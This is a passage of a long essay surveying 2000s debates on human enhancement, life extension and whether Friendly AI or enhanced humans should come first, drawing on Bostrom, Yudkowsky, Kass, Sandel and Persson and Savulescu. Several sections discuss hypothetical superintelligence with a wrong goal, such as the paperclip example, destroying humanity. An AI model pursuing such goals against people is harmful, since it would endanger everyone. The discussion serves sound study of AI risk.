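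Bostrom and Ord considered several explanations. Evolution may well have produced the best size of heart for a human body, but people did not evolve for a life of reading and abstract argument. Changing average intelligence would also be disruptive, since schools would need new curricula and very clever children might be hard work for their parents. But schools rewrite their curricula anyway, and the disruption would happen once, while the benefits would last. Nobody can predict all the effects, but the surprises may be good ones. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could not have foreseen literature or music if it had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern people.

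They also gave an example. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply, and it will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Suppose the poison would lower the average IQ from 100 to 95, and the therapy would bring it back to 100. Most people would use the therapy. Many years later the poison begins to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 on the old scale unless somebody stops it. It would be absurd to add more poison to keep the average at 100. But if it is good to let the average rise to 105 this way, it should also be good to reach 105 by giving people the therapy when the water was never poisoned.

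Bostrom and Ord call this the double reversal test. It is a strong argument about outcomes, because anyone who refuses to restore the poison has already weighed the risks and disruption of change. The test does not favour every change. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would need new clothes, cars and doorways and would gain little, so it is reasonable to leave average height alone.

The argument assumes a medically safe and affordable treatment, which nobody had for intelligence in 2006. It also leaves a gap, which Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Poisoning the water harms people, while declining to offer a therapy only fails to help them, so a person can consistently refuse to poison the water and feel no duty to offer the therapy. The example therefore gives good reason to think that a safely enhanced population would be better off, but not that everyone who withholds enhancement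 does wrong. Bostrom and Ord also expected smarter people to be better at spotting and preventing threats to civilization, which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu would soon dispute.

### Who has a complaint?

If a government forbids a 60-year-old woman to take a drug that slows ageing, she is worse off and can blame the government. She would be just as badly off if the drug did not exist because nobody had paid for the research, but it would be much harder to say who had wronged her.

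Anders Sandberg distinguished between these cases in a talk to transhumanists in Berlin in June 2001, later published as *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013). Morphological freedom is the right to modify one's own body as one wishes. Sandberg derived it from the rights to live and to seek happiness, arguing that people can do neither unless they are free to act, and that freedom is worth little to someone whose body others control. He also held that freedom of thought includes the freedom to change one's brain, because thinking depends on the brain.

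Sandberg described this as a negative right, so if he wanted green skin, others could not rightly stop him, but they would not have to help. The right also protects people who do not want to change. He imagined an official who tries to save money by making disabled people accept a cure, although some of them regard the disability as part of who they are. He thought protection against this kind of coercion was possibly the best reason to recognize the right.

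A critic in The New Atlantis called morphological freedom an attempt to push modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme". Sandberg did claim too much when he said that no social circumstances could justify overruling it, since some modifications might make a person dangerous to others. The 60-year-old woman needs only a more modest version, which can be overruled to prevent serious harm to others.

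On Sandberg's account, a ban wrongs someone who wants enhancement, but a refusal to fund it does not. Moral philosophers often draw a similar distinction between doing harm and allowing it. It seems worse to hold back a lifeguard than to stay on the beach yourself, even if the swimmer drowns either way. But staying on the beach can still be wrong, particularly if the rescue would have been easy, and Sandberg accepted that compassion may require help where rights do not. "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" appeals to this kind of duty to help. Before the hearing, the king has not forbidden anyone to build a missile, but he is at fault for spending the money on fighting tigers and building a second railway line instead.

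Where the state pays for most medicine, refusing to fund a treatment can work much like a ban for poor people. Sandberg gave the example of Sweden, which had stopped subsidizing the impotence drug Viagra and the slimming drug Xenical because it regarded them as "lifestyle medication". Patients could still buy the drugs with their own money. They could also apply for an exception, but the Cabinet decided each case, and under Swedish law the details became public.

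Sandberg limited his argument to informed, consenting adults, so it does not cover the couple who want to choose among five embryos. Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, proposed in 2001, addresses their choice. He argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, or at least as good a life as any of the others, given the available information. He applied this to genes for intelligence as well as disease, and he would allow such selection even if it made society more unequal.

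"Should" here could mean that parents have a reason to select or that they have an obligation to. Robert Sparrow objected in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007) that Savulescu moves from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children to the far stronger claim that they have an obligation to produce the best child they can. Even very good parents do not do everything that would be best for the children they already have. Sparrow's objection is convincing against an obligation, but parents need only a reason to select in order to object to a law that forbids selection.

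Their future child is in a different position because of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit named in 1984. If a law stops the couple from seeing the scores and they implant the lower-scoring embryo, the child has no complaint, because without the law that child would not exist. The law may still wrong the parents, but it does not deprive any child of a better mind.

Savulescu's principle avoids the problem because it compares possible lives and does not require a victim. Bostrom and Ord give a reason to think such comparisons matter. Hardly anyone would approve of parents who deliberately selected an embryo with a disorder that causes severe intellectual disability, even if the child had a life worth living and could not have existed otherwise. If that choice is bad, it must be for a reason other than harm to the child, and the same reason might favour selecting for higher intelligence.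 But the reason might be much weaker in that case, because the difference between a severe disability and an ordinary mind usually matters more to a life than the difference between an ordinary mind and a slightly better one.

Germline editing is closer to treating an adult, because refusing to edit can leave a particular person worse off. A botched edit likewise harms a particular child, which is why Broderick's objection to experiments on children is so serious.

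A delay of several generations would bring the non-identity problem back even for treatments given to adults. Large changes in technology affect whom people meet and when they conceive, which changes who is born. Someone born in 2080 into a world without a cure for ageing might never have existed if an earlier generation had developed one. People who are already alive when others decide to delay therefore have the clearest complaint.

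### The case for leaving human nature alone

The best-known opponents of enhancement in these years belonged to the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. Its chairman was Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, and its members included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the philosopher Michael Sandel. *Beyond Therapy* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2003) set out the Council's worries at length but made no recommendations. Kass (2003) explained his own worries in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*. He began with common objections about safety, fairness and freedom, each of which he thought had some force but did not go deep enough.

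Kass expected that no drug for self-improvement would be entirely safe, because anything strong enough to improve one part of the body can damage another. Yet he accepted that free and properly informed people may choose to take that risk. His safety objection therefore doesn't rule out enhancement for adult volunteers, but it still applies to children.

One worry about fairness is that the rich will buy better minds and leave everyone else further behind. Bostrom and Ord asked in reply whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better, when only elites could go to school, if nobody had learned to read. These are good reasons to prefer subsidies to a ban. Bostrom and Ord admitted that the reversal test is less useful for people in the middle, because making an average person either cleverer or less clever makes society less equal.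 Sandberg expected prices to fall, as they do for most technologies. Bostrom thought fairness was a reason to hurry, because people who die before an enhancement arrives never have access to it.

Another worry about fairness is that enhancement is pointless if everyone has it. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asked what the status of Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. Improvements that only help people outrank others cancel out when everyone has them. But greater intelligence also helps people cure diseases and understand things, and those benefits don't disappear when others share them.

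Kass also feared that enhancements would become compulsory in practice once enough people used them. A football player who refuses steroids may get hurt if all the opposing linemen take them. If most children took memory drugs, parents who refused them might seem neglectful. Sandberg's right to refuse would protect such people from force but not from competition. But competition also makes it nearly impossible to go through life without learning to read, and few people resent this, because reading is worth having even when everybody can do it. The pressure to keep up is therefore a good reason to ban steroids in sport, where they mainly affect who wins, but a much weaker reason to ban a safe drug that improves memory.

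Children cannot consent to traits that their parents choose for them. Kass imagined musicians selecting a child with genes for perfect pitch, and thought such choices would add to the power that parents already have and sometimes abuse. Sandel was less persuaded by the objection that this denies the child an open future. According to a University of Maryland summary of his argument, he pointed out that nobody really has an open future, because everyone's future depends to some extent on the genetic lottery. The non-identity problem weakens the objection further, since the child with perfect pitch would not have existed if the parents had chosen differently. A reasonable concern remains about how such parents will treat a child who prefers something other than music, such as football.

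Sandel himself objected to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004), he opposed enhancement as an attempt to remake nature, including human nature, to suit human desires. He wanted people to recognize that life is a gift, that their talents are not wholly their own doing, and that not everything in the world is theirs to use as they like. He thought parents in particular should be "open to the unbidden", ready to accept children they did not design. His position seems to pass the reversal test, because he apparently thought that parents already control their children too much and that less control would be better.

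Kass agreed with Sandel about humility but saw that it does not settle which changes to make. Smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease are also part of what nature gives, and gratitude for life in general is no guide to which gifts to refuse. Kass thought that opponents of enhancement had to identify something specifically good in human nature as it is. This criticism is sound, and it leaves Sandel with a warning about parents' motives but little case against any particular treatment. The philosopher Frances Kamm disputed the warning too. She argued that parents who seek good traits before a child exists are not rejecting anyone, and that they can still love the child if those traits never appear.

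Kass thought that one of the good things in human nature is the connection between what people do and how they improve. A woman who overcomes her fears by facing them can understand how she has changed, which she could not do if she took a pill and only felt its effects. He allowed, however, that a student who takes a drug to stay alert may still do all the learning herself. Much of what people hope for from cognitive enhancement is help of this kind.

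Kass also thought a limited life was a good worth protecting. He believed that people take what they do seriously, and want children, partly because they know they will die. He argued that if fathers stayed as vigorous as 30-year-olds, their sons would never surpass them and nobody would have a reason to retire. He also thought death would be harder to bear without a gradual decline to prepare for it. In Bostrom's fable, the dragon's chief defender uses several of Kass's phrases almost word for word. The Council added that organizations might stagnate under leaders who stayed for decades, and that societies might lose interest in raising children, since birth rates had fallen in the twentieth century as lives grew longer.

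Kass conceded that it would be hard to object to one person choosing to live thirty more healthy years, but he claimed that everyone could end up worse off if everyone did the same. This matters for withholding because a ban needs to be justified by harm to others. Fukuyama was prepared to support a ban. Asked whether a government has the right to tell its citizens that they have to die, he answered "Absolutely", according to *The Case for Enhancing People*, the journalist Ronald Bailey's later point-by-point reply to the Council in The New Atlantis.

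Some of the best replies came from within the Council. Sandel asked whether people were more virtuous when the average lifespan was 48 rather than 78, and if so, whether anyone should wish for shorter lives. Bailey added that ambitious young people do not wait for their elders to die. Bill Gates founded Microsoft at 19, and term limits keep presidents from staying on. These examples show that societies can adapt, but they are only a rough guide to a world without ageing. A large part of the rise from 48 to 78 came from fewer children dying, and the Council was right that the maximum lifespan had hardly moved.

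The Council also said that it "would not favor rolling back the average lifespan". Bostrom and Ord replied that if both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, the Council needed to argue that the present one is best. The Council had begun to do so, saying that people now live long enough to know their grandchildren while families still span only three or four generations. That is a good feature of present lives, but it is hard to see why knowing one's great-great-grandchildren would spoil it. The argument is certainly too weak to justify making a 60-year-old die sooner than she has to.

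Fukuyama's best-known objection was about equality. In *Transhumanism* (2004), written for *Foreign Policy*, he named transhumanism as one of the world's most dangerous ideas. He argued that people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence, and that transhumanists want to modify that essence. He feared that people would "nibble at biotechnology's tempting offerings" without noticing the moral harm, though he did not expect a sudden mass conversion.

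Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, replied that the argument fails however one defines the essence. If it is something found only in human biology, it cannot be what gives people rights, because a conscious visitor from space who could act morally would deserve them too. If it is the capacity to act morally, a better memory or a longer life does not take it away. This shows that enhanced and unenhanced people ought to have equal rights, but not that the enhanced would keep respecting everyone else's. Bostrom agreed that discrimination in either direction was a real danger. That danger is a reason for strong laws and wide access, and it grows with the gap between the enhanced and the unenhanced. Minds as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might threaten equality before the law, though a few extra IQ points would not.

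### Astronomical waste

The arguments so far mostly concern people who are alive now or soon will be, but in 2003 Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster, a loss he called "astronomical waste". The number would be vastly larger if computers could run human minds.

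Bostrom concluded that anyone who takes an impersonal view and wants as much well-being as possible should care more about avoiding extinction than about moving fast, despite what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. If the future could last a billion years and each year is worth about the same, raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth waiting a century to lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million.

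The calculation assumes that possible people count as much as actual ones and that lives in the distant future matter as much as lives today. It also applies only to delays that reduce the overall risk. Waiting a century gives people time to make AI safe, but a nuclear war or an engineered plague could happen during that century.

On a person-affecting view, we have to weigh safety against speed, whereas on the impersonal view safety takes priority whenever the two conflict. If nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would deprive six billion people of an average of about 40 years each, which is dreadful but comparable to other great evils such as poverty and disease. But Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive into an age of enormously long lives and greater mental powers. If so, they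 have a huge amount to gain, which they would lose if humanity destroyed itself or if they died of old age before the technology arrived.

This divides the opponents of delay. In the fable, Bostrom called the search for a cure for ageing "an urgent, screaming moral imperative", and on a person-affecting view it may well be. On the impersonal view, deaths from ageing are just as bad for those who die, but even a very small reduction in existential risk matters more. A funder who accepts the impersonal view has a reason to spend on safety and leave ageing research to others, but the view gives no reason to ban a treatment for ageing unless the treatment itself makes extinction more likely.

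Intelligence enhancement is a harder case because smarter people might make extinction more or less likely. On the impersonal view, withholding enhancement could be a far graver mistake than any the fable describes if it would have made extinction less likely. But if enhancement would make extinction more likely, the 10 million years would count in favour of a ban.

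## 2003 to 2008: the argument for building a Friendly AI first

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave a reason to want superintelligence soon, although he argued the same year that safety matters far more than speed. If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks whatever they do first. A superintelligence that cared about people could protect them from other dangers, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence as well. He concluded that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

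Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to provide most of what transhumanists wanted from enhancement. It could stop and reverse ageing, and help people vastly increase their intellectual and emotional abilities. But its makers might build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might give it the wrong goal. His example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into factories for them. He thought that a superintelligence with one clear top goal would keep it, just as someone who truly cares about you does not want to become someone who would hurt you. The same would be true of a bad goal, so the makers have to get the goal right at the start.

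The argument for building superintelligence first assumes it is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first, and a 64% chance if nanotechnology does. But if the danger from nanotechnology is only 10%, and programmers can use the extra time to reduce the danger from superintelligence to 5%, humanity's chance of surviving with nanotechnology first is about 86%.

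Bostrom did not apply this reasoning to enhancement. The case for delaying superintelligence may be stronger there, because smarter people, unlike nanoweapons, might make superintelligence safer. As an invented example, suppose that building a superintelligence carries a 50% risk of disaster if people of present ability do it and a 30% risk if enhanced people do, and that waiting for enhanced people carries a 10% risk of some other catastrophe. Enhancing people first then raises the chance of survival from 50% to 63%. If enhanced people could only reduce the risk to 45%, the chance of survival would be 49.5%, slightly worse than without the wait. The example assumes that nobody builds a superintelligence during the wait.

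### Improving people's judgement in a model

One reason to want smarter people before superintelligence is that people today may not know what to ask of it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI work this out. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. The AI would reason similarly about all of humanity, trying to find out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and "had grown up farther together".

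To do this, the AI would build a model of each person's mind, as detailed as it needed. It would predict how that person's opinions would change with new knowledge, a year of thought or fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky counted thinking smarter as part of thinking faster, so the AI could also predict what someone would want with more neurons. People would get the benefit of enhanced judgement before anyone had surgery or edited a child's genes. The year before, Bostrom had briefly suggested a similar idea, that people could ask a superintelligence how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think.

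The AI would act where the predicted wishes strongly agreed and leave other matters open. Yudkowsky wanted it to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and to be cautious about wishes that present-day people could not understand. He meant the arrangement to be temporary. It would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", after which people could replace it.

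Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's readers, asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on what she called an alien gift. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI was the best solution he could imagine, and that humanity would still in a sense be solving its own problems, because the programmers and donors were human. Humans may deserve the credit on that account, but his answer gives no reason why people could not improve themselves first.

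The plan also leaves the hardest work to people of present ability. Yudkowsky wrote that choosing a good goal for the AI was easier than designing a system that would pursue any chosen goal without wiping out humanity, and he did not attempt the design in that paper. Somebody would also have to decide whether to trust the result. He considered giving that decision to a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and could only accept or reject it. But he pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of what Americans accepted in 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with a present-day mind might reject a good future for similar reasons. Wiser programmers and a wiser judge would help greatly, so there is still a case for enhancing people before building the AI, although the plan makes it less necessary.

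Yudkowsky listed other problems. People's wishes might not agree even after this improvement, or a selfish majority might outvote a kind minority. A model detailed enough to predict a person might itself be a person, in which case the AI would be experimenting on people after all. He had no answer to this last problem yet, and he warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* later compared a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid of cells. If the AI acts on what the hunter-gatherer would want with far more knowledge, it may end up serving an imagined person who cares about nothing the real one does. This worry is reasonable. Real enhancement could change his values just as much, but he could try a small change, see how he liked it and refuse the next one.

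### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reasons for working on AI instead of enhancement in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky (2008) assumed that people must some day face minds smarter than their own, and that if the first encounter goes well, those minds can help with later ones. Some people would prefer the first such minds to be enhanced humans. He wanted to ask whether that was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option that did not exist.

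He chose a deliberately extreme case, in which researchers scan someone's brain neuron by neuron, run it on a computer and slowly upgrade it to superintelligence, all before anyone builds an AI. He thought this very unlikely, for several reasons:

- The computer would have to be considerably more powerful than a brain, because it would have to reproduce every biological accident that affects thinking.
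- The scan would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined.
- Researchers would have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years beforehand, and would have learned from them.
- To make the scanned mind more intelligent, they would need to understand very well how the brain produces intelligence.

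People with such computers and such knowledge could probably have built an AI already.

Nanotechnology may not be necessary to scan a brain. Yudkowsky himself mentioned a 1989 suggestion by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that better electron microscopes or optical methods might be enough. Copying a mind also takes less understanding than improving it. Engineers who didn't understand how a scanned scientist thinks could still run a thousand copies of her at ten times normal speed. None of the copies would be cleverer than she is, but together they might do a lot of AI safety research.

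Even so, he was probably right about the order, because AI may require only part of the knowledge needed for uploading. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argued that researchers who understood only some of the brain's algorithms might build a brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a particular person's mind. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to a later book by Bostrom, an AI based on only a few insights about the brain might be very unlike a human. People who work on uploading because they distrust AI could therefore help create an AI that is especially unlike a human.

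Yudkowsky compared upgrading a human with enlarging a bird. He thought that building a Boeing 747 from nothing, though hard, would be easier than redesigning a bird in stages until it was as large and fast as a 747, with every stage able to survive, and then making all those changes to a living bird without hurting it. In his metaphor, the 747 could then upgrade the bird.

The comparison is apt for creating superintelligence but misleading for making people somewhat more capable than they are today. Poultry breeders have produced chickens several times heavier than those of the 1950s without understanding how genes build a chicken. Many of these birds have weak legs and hearts, so Yudkowsky was also right to worry about side effects.

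Yudkowsky also claimed that engineers cannot put the essence of flight into a machine while flight is still a mystery to them. This turned out to be wrong for intelligence, because engineers have made very capable AI by training large neural networks that they only partly understand. AI was therefore easier to build than the comparison with flight suggests, which makes it even more likely to arrive before enhanced people. But building AI without fully understanding it also makes the first superintelligence less likely to be friendly. Earlier in the chapter, Yudkowsky had warned that researchers might accumulate methods that work without understanding the whole system, and then believe for no good reason that it would be friendly. It would be unwise to let a superintelligence that nobody understands enhance people.

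### Gains that are too small or too dangerous

Yudkowsky argued that small improvements to people would not help much and large ones would be dangerous. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is very different from raising a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range. Caffeine or piracetam, a drug some people take to improve memory, might make someone a little smarter, but neither will make anyone much smarter than Einstein. If enhancement only produces people as clever as some who already exist, it may be quicker to recruit one of them to work on the problem.

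This is a strong argument against small programmes. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160. If the same curve applied worldwide, there would be about 260,000 such people. A project that spent twenty years raising a hundred more would hardly add to the supply, and it would find it as hard as any recruiter does to persuade them to work on AI safety. The argument is weaker against very large-scale enhancement. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the number of people above 160 would grow to about a million. The argument also does not apply to creating people cleverer than anyone alive, since no recruiter can find such people.

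Yudkowsky thought people exaggerate differences in human intelligence. He wrote that the range from "village idiot to Einstein" is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to outclass even the cleverest enhanced person, but such a person might still do useful work before a superintelligence exists. Einstein worked out general relativity and ordinary physicists of his time did not, although the difference in their intelligence is tiny on Yudkowsky's scale.

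Large improvements have other problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that the parts of the brain work properly only within narrow limits, and that a change in the balance of its chemical signals can trigger schizophrenia. The further an enhancement takes someone from the conditions the brain evolved for, the greater the danger of insanity. An evil person with superhuman intelligence could threaten the whole world, and Yudkowsky wondered whether such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He granted that a kind human already has the complicated moral sense that programmers would somehow have to give an AI. But engineers can design an AI with several layers of precautions and wide safety margins, which the brain did not evolve to have.

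That comparison is unfair to enhancement, because he set a carefully designed AI against an enhanced human with no special safeguards. Engineers who train an AI they do not understand cannot count on those safety margins either. People who enhance humans could also take precautions, such as starting with small, reversible changes to adults of known good character and having members of a group watch one another for signs of madness or cruelty. These precautions would work best while the enhanced people were not much cleverer than everyone else.

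There is also a middle range, which might include a few people slightly more capable than anyone alive, or a great many people as capable as today's best. Yudkowsky did not show that such enhancement would be useless or too dangerous, and he later came to favour it.

### Waiting for smarter people

Yudkowsky also made an argument that does not depend on uploading. Suppose everyone who wants to make AI safe stops working on it and waits for enhanced people to do the job better. If AI arrives before those people are ready, the wait could be fatal. If enhancement arrives long before AI, working in the meantime might have been unnecessary but would have done no harm. He therefore thought that deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help only in a small range of circumstances.

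Yudkowsky expected biological enhancement to be slow, because regulators might refuse to approve the experiments and even geniuses take years to learn their work. He cited the rule that it takes at least ten years of effort to excel in any field. If a couple had selected an embryo in 2006 and the child had begun training at 18, the child would have reached that level in about 2035.

These arguments are a convincing case against abandoning AI safety, but they do not count against enhancement research. Yudkowsky said it would be just as wrong to stake everything on AI arriving first. He told people who hoped for enhanced researchers that they would have to work hard to speed up enhancement, and said he would be pleasantly surprised if they succeeded.

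He also assumed that work on Friendly AI does no harm. In 2008 he meant work that would end in building one. If some discoveries along the way help careless people build an unfriendly AI sooner, it might be better to delay those discoveries until smarter people can use them safely. Research that only makes AI safer does not have this problem.

The other way to give enhancement more time is to hold AI back. Yudkowsky thought this impractical. A small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing a dangerous one requires most people to cooperate, and stopping it completely usually requires everyone. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than changing global politics. He was probably right at the time, since few people outside a small circle took the danger seriously. But this was a judgement about politics, which can change much faster than the difficulty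 of uploading a brain.

### Whether AI will come first and whether it should

The argument about uploading is a forecast that AI will come first, and so far it has held up well. But it covers any kind of AI, including the kind that kills everyone, so although it gives people a reason to prepare for AI, it doesn't show that AI coming first would be good. If people of present ability cannot make a superintelligence friendly, they have a reason to slow AI down or speed up enhancement.

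Yudkowsky suggested deciding which of two technologies should come first by asking whether each would help people deal with the other. He put Friendly AI before nanotechnology because nanotechnology would not make AI any friendlier. The test does not settle whether Friendly AI should come before enhancement, because each would help with the other. A Friendly AI could enhance people more safely than doctors could, but Yudkowsky accepted that enhanced people would find it easier to build a Friendly AI. The answer therefore depends on which is more dangerous to attempt first, and on whether people can change the order at all. He doubted that they could if one technology is naturally much easier than the other.

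Yudkowsky admitted that he was not at all sure that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement. If one of the many conceivable ways to enhance people proved easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to reduce existential risk, he wrote, "I may switch jobs". He wanted people to stop assuming that enhancement is the easy and safe choice. The chapter gives good reasons to question that assumption, but it doesn't give good reasons to believe that AI is the safe choice.

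### Embryo selection and drugs

Most of the difficulties with uploading do not apply to simpler kinds of enhancement. A clinic can rank embryos without scanning a brain or knowing how brains work, because a polygenic score requires only statistics about genes and traits. People can also take a drug without understanding how the drug works.

| Possible difficulty | Upgrading a scanned brain | Embryo selection | Drugs |
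|---|---|---|---|
| Requires technology that would probably produce AI first | Yes | No | No |
| May drive people insane | Yes, if the changes are large | Less likely, since the child's genes come from the parents | Possible, but people can usually stop taking them |
| Cannot produce anyone cleverer than today's best | No | Probably, if parents choose once among a few embryos | Yes, for the drugs Yudkowsky discussed |
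| Takes too long | Probably | Yes, if AI arrives within about 30 years | No |

Drugs work quickly but have weak effects, while embryo selection is slow and, at least at first, also weak. Neither was likely to produce a team of superhuman AI researchers soon enough, so Yudkowsky's decision to work on AI made sense even though his main example was uploading. This argument doesn't apply to parents and patients who want enhancement for other reasons.

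In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce predicts that people will edit first single genes and then hundreds of them, with help from AI that is good only at narrow tasks. He expects each improvement to make people better at finding the next, until they become superintelligent. If the edits have to be made in embryos, each round takes a generation. Pearce's route also works only if AI becomes very good at genetics without becoming generally intelligent before the process is finished.

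But enhanced people may not have to keep up with machines. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that to match them in speed and capacity, people would probably have to give up their biological brains (Chalmers 2014, *Mind Uploading*). The researcher Carl Shulman points out that enhancement could still be valuable if it helped people make better decisions at the start, such as how to align the first advanced AI. He doubts that current methods will achieve much before that AI arrives, and thinks enhanced people could keep up with it for no more than a few weeks or months (Shulman 2023, *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*). On this view, enhancement has to come early to affect how superintelligence turns out, but it does not have to produce a superintelligence itself.

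### Longer lives

Hardly any of this applies to treatments for ageing. Developing a drug that keeps a 60-year-old woman healthy does not require understanding her brain or making her cleverer than Einstein. Yudkowsky did expect a Friendly AI with nanotechnology to do much better than ordinary medicine. He thought it might make living cells programmable, which would eliminate cancer, diabetes and obesity together. That is a good reason to want a Friendly AI, but a woman who was 60 when he drafted the chapter in 2006 is now 80, and there is still no superintelligence to treat her.

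If Yudkowsky was right in 2006, AI safety could not have made good use of most of the money that went to biology, so stopping research on ageing to free up money would have done little for AI safety. He wanted considerably more money for talented young scientists who already cared about the problem, but he feared that very large grants would mostly attract people who would describe their existing work as Friendly AI research to get the money.

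People who want very long lives have a personal reason to care about AI safety. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who never aged would still die in accidents. If their risk of death stayed at one in 2,000 a year, they would live about 2,000 years on average. But if there were also a 1% chance of human extinction each year, the average would fall to about 95 years.

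## 2008 to 2014: would smarter people make the world safer?

Bostrom and Ord expected smarter people to be better at preventing catastrophes. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu warned, in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, that smarter people might also be better at causing them. This was a surprising warning from Savulescu, who had been telling parents to select embryos for intelligence. The argument had five steps:

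1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Science keeps giving small groups, and even individuals, better means of killing millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
3. Among billions of people there will always be a few who want to use those means, unless humanity becomes morally much better.
4. Nobody knows how to make people that much better, or is likely to find out soon.
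5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until moral enhancement catches up.

Moral enhancement means improving people's motives and moral dispositions. Persson and Savulescu mostly had altruism and a sense of justice in mind. They doubted that education would be enough and wanted to add drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods. They thought the use of any safe and effective method should be compulsory.

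Persson and Savulescu (2011) wrote in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human moral feelings evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings. In the twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. They thought that in this century perhaps millions of people would gain similar power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

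An invented example shows how enhancement could add to the danger. Suppose that one person in ten million, or about 820 people worldwide, would kill millions of others if they could, and that making the weapon takes an IQ above 145. On the usual bell curve, about one of the 820 is clever enough. If everyone's score rose by 5 points, about three would be. The number of people above 145 who might work on defences would also grow, from 11 million to 31 million. The effect on overall danger depends on whether one successful attacker can do more damage than all those defenders can prevent.

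### Harming and helping

Persson and Savulescu's example was the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which a man killed 32 people with two handguns in a couple of minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives that quickly. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. A health worker can give 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps about as fast as a gunman can shoot 32 people. Vaccines take a long time to develop, but semi-automatic handguns also took a long time.

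Persson and Savulescu answered that people rarely get a chance like Schuringa's to save many people. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but they can save that many only if something else has already put those people in danger. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country. Someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people as the campaign saved, and much faster. Spreading a disease also takes less knowledge than preventing it. English colonists infected Australian Aboriginal people and American Indians just by handing out contaminated blankets.

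Persson and Savulescu compared a life to a house of cards to show why it is easier to kill someone than to keep them alive. Staying alive depends on countless conditions, and a killer has to remove only one. A rescuer secures one condition on one occasion, and the person still needs all the others. For the same reason, someone with enough nuclear weapons could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which Persson and Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", but nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

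They made the stronger case in this exchange, but their examples do not support the warning about intelligence. Driving into a crowd or handing out infected blankets takes little intelligence, so making people smarter would not make such crimes much more common. Enhancement adds to the danger only where causing harm is difficult, such as designing a new virus. An attacker who tries this also has to get many things right without arousing suspicion or dying of the disease first. The attacker's advantage is therefore smallest in the cases where extra intelligence would help most, although it may still be large.

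Ordinary progress could also matter more than enhancement. If better laboratory tools lowered the IQ needed to build the weapon from 145 to 130, about 19 of the 820 people in the example could build it, even if no one became smarter.

Harris pointed out that people can cause disasters without wanting to. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that a global village would have its global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. People would still make mistakes if they were kinder, but might make fewer if they were cleverer. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence was a danger. They had claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary for humanity's safety, not that it would be enough.

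### Does cognitive enhancement have to wait?

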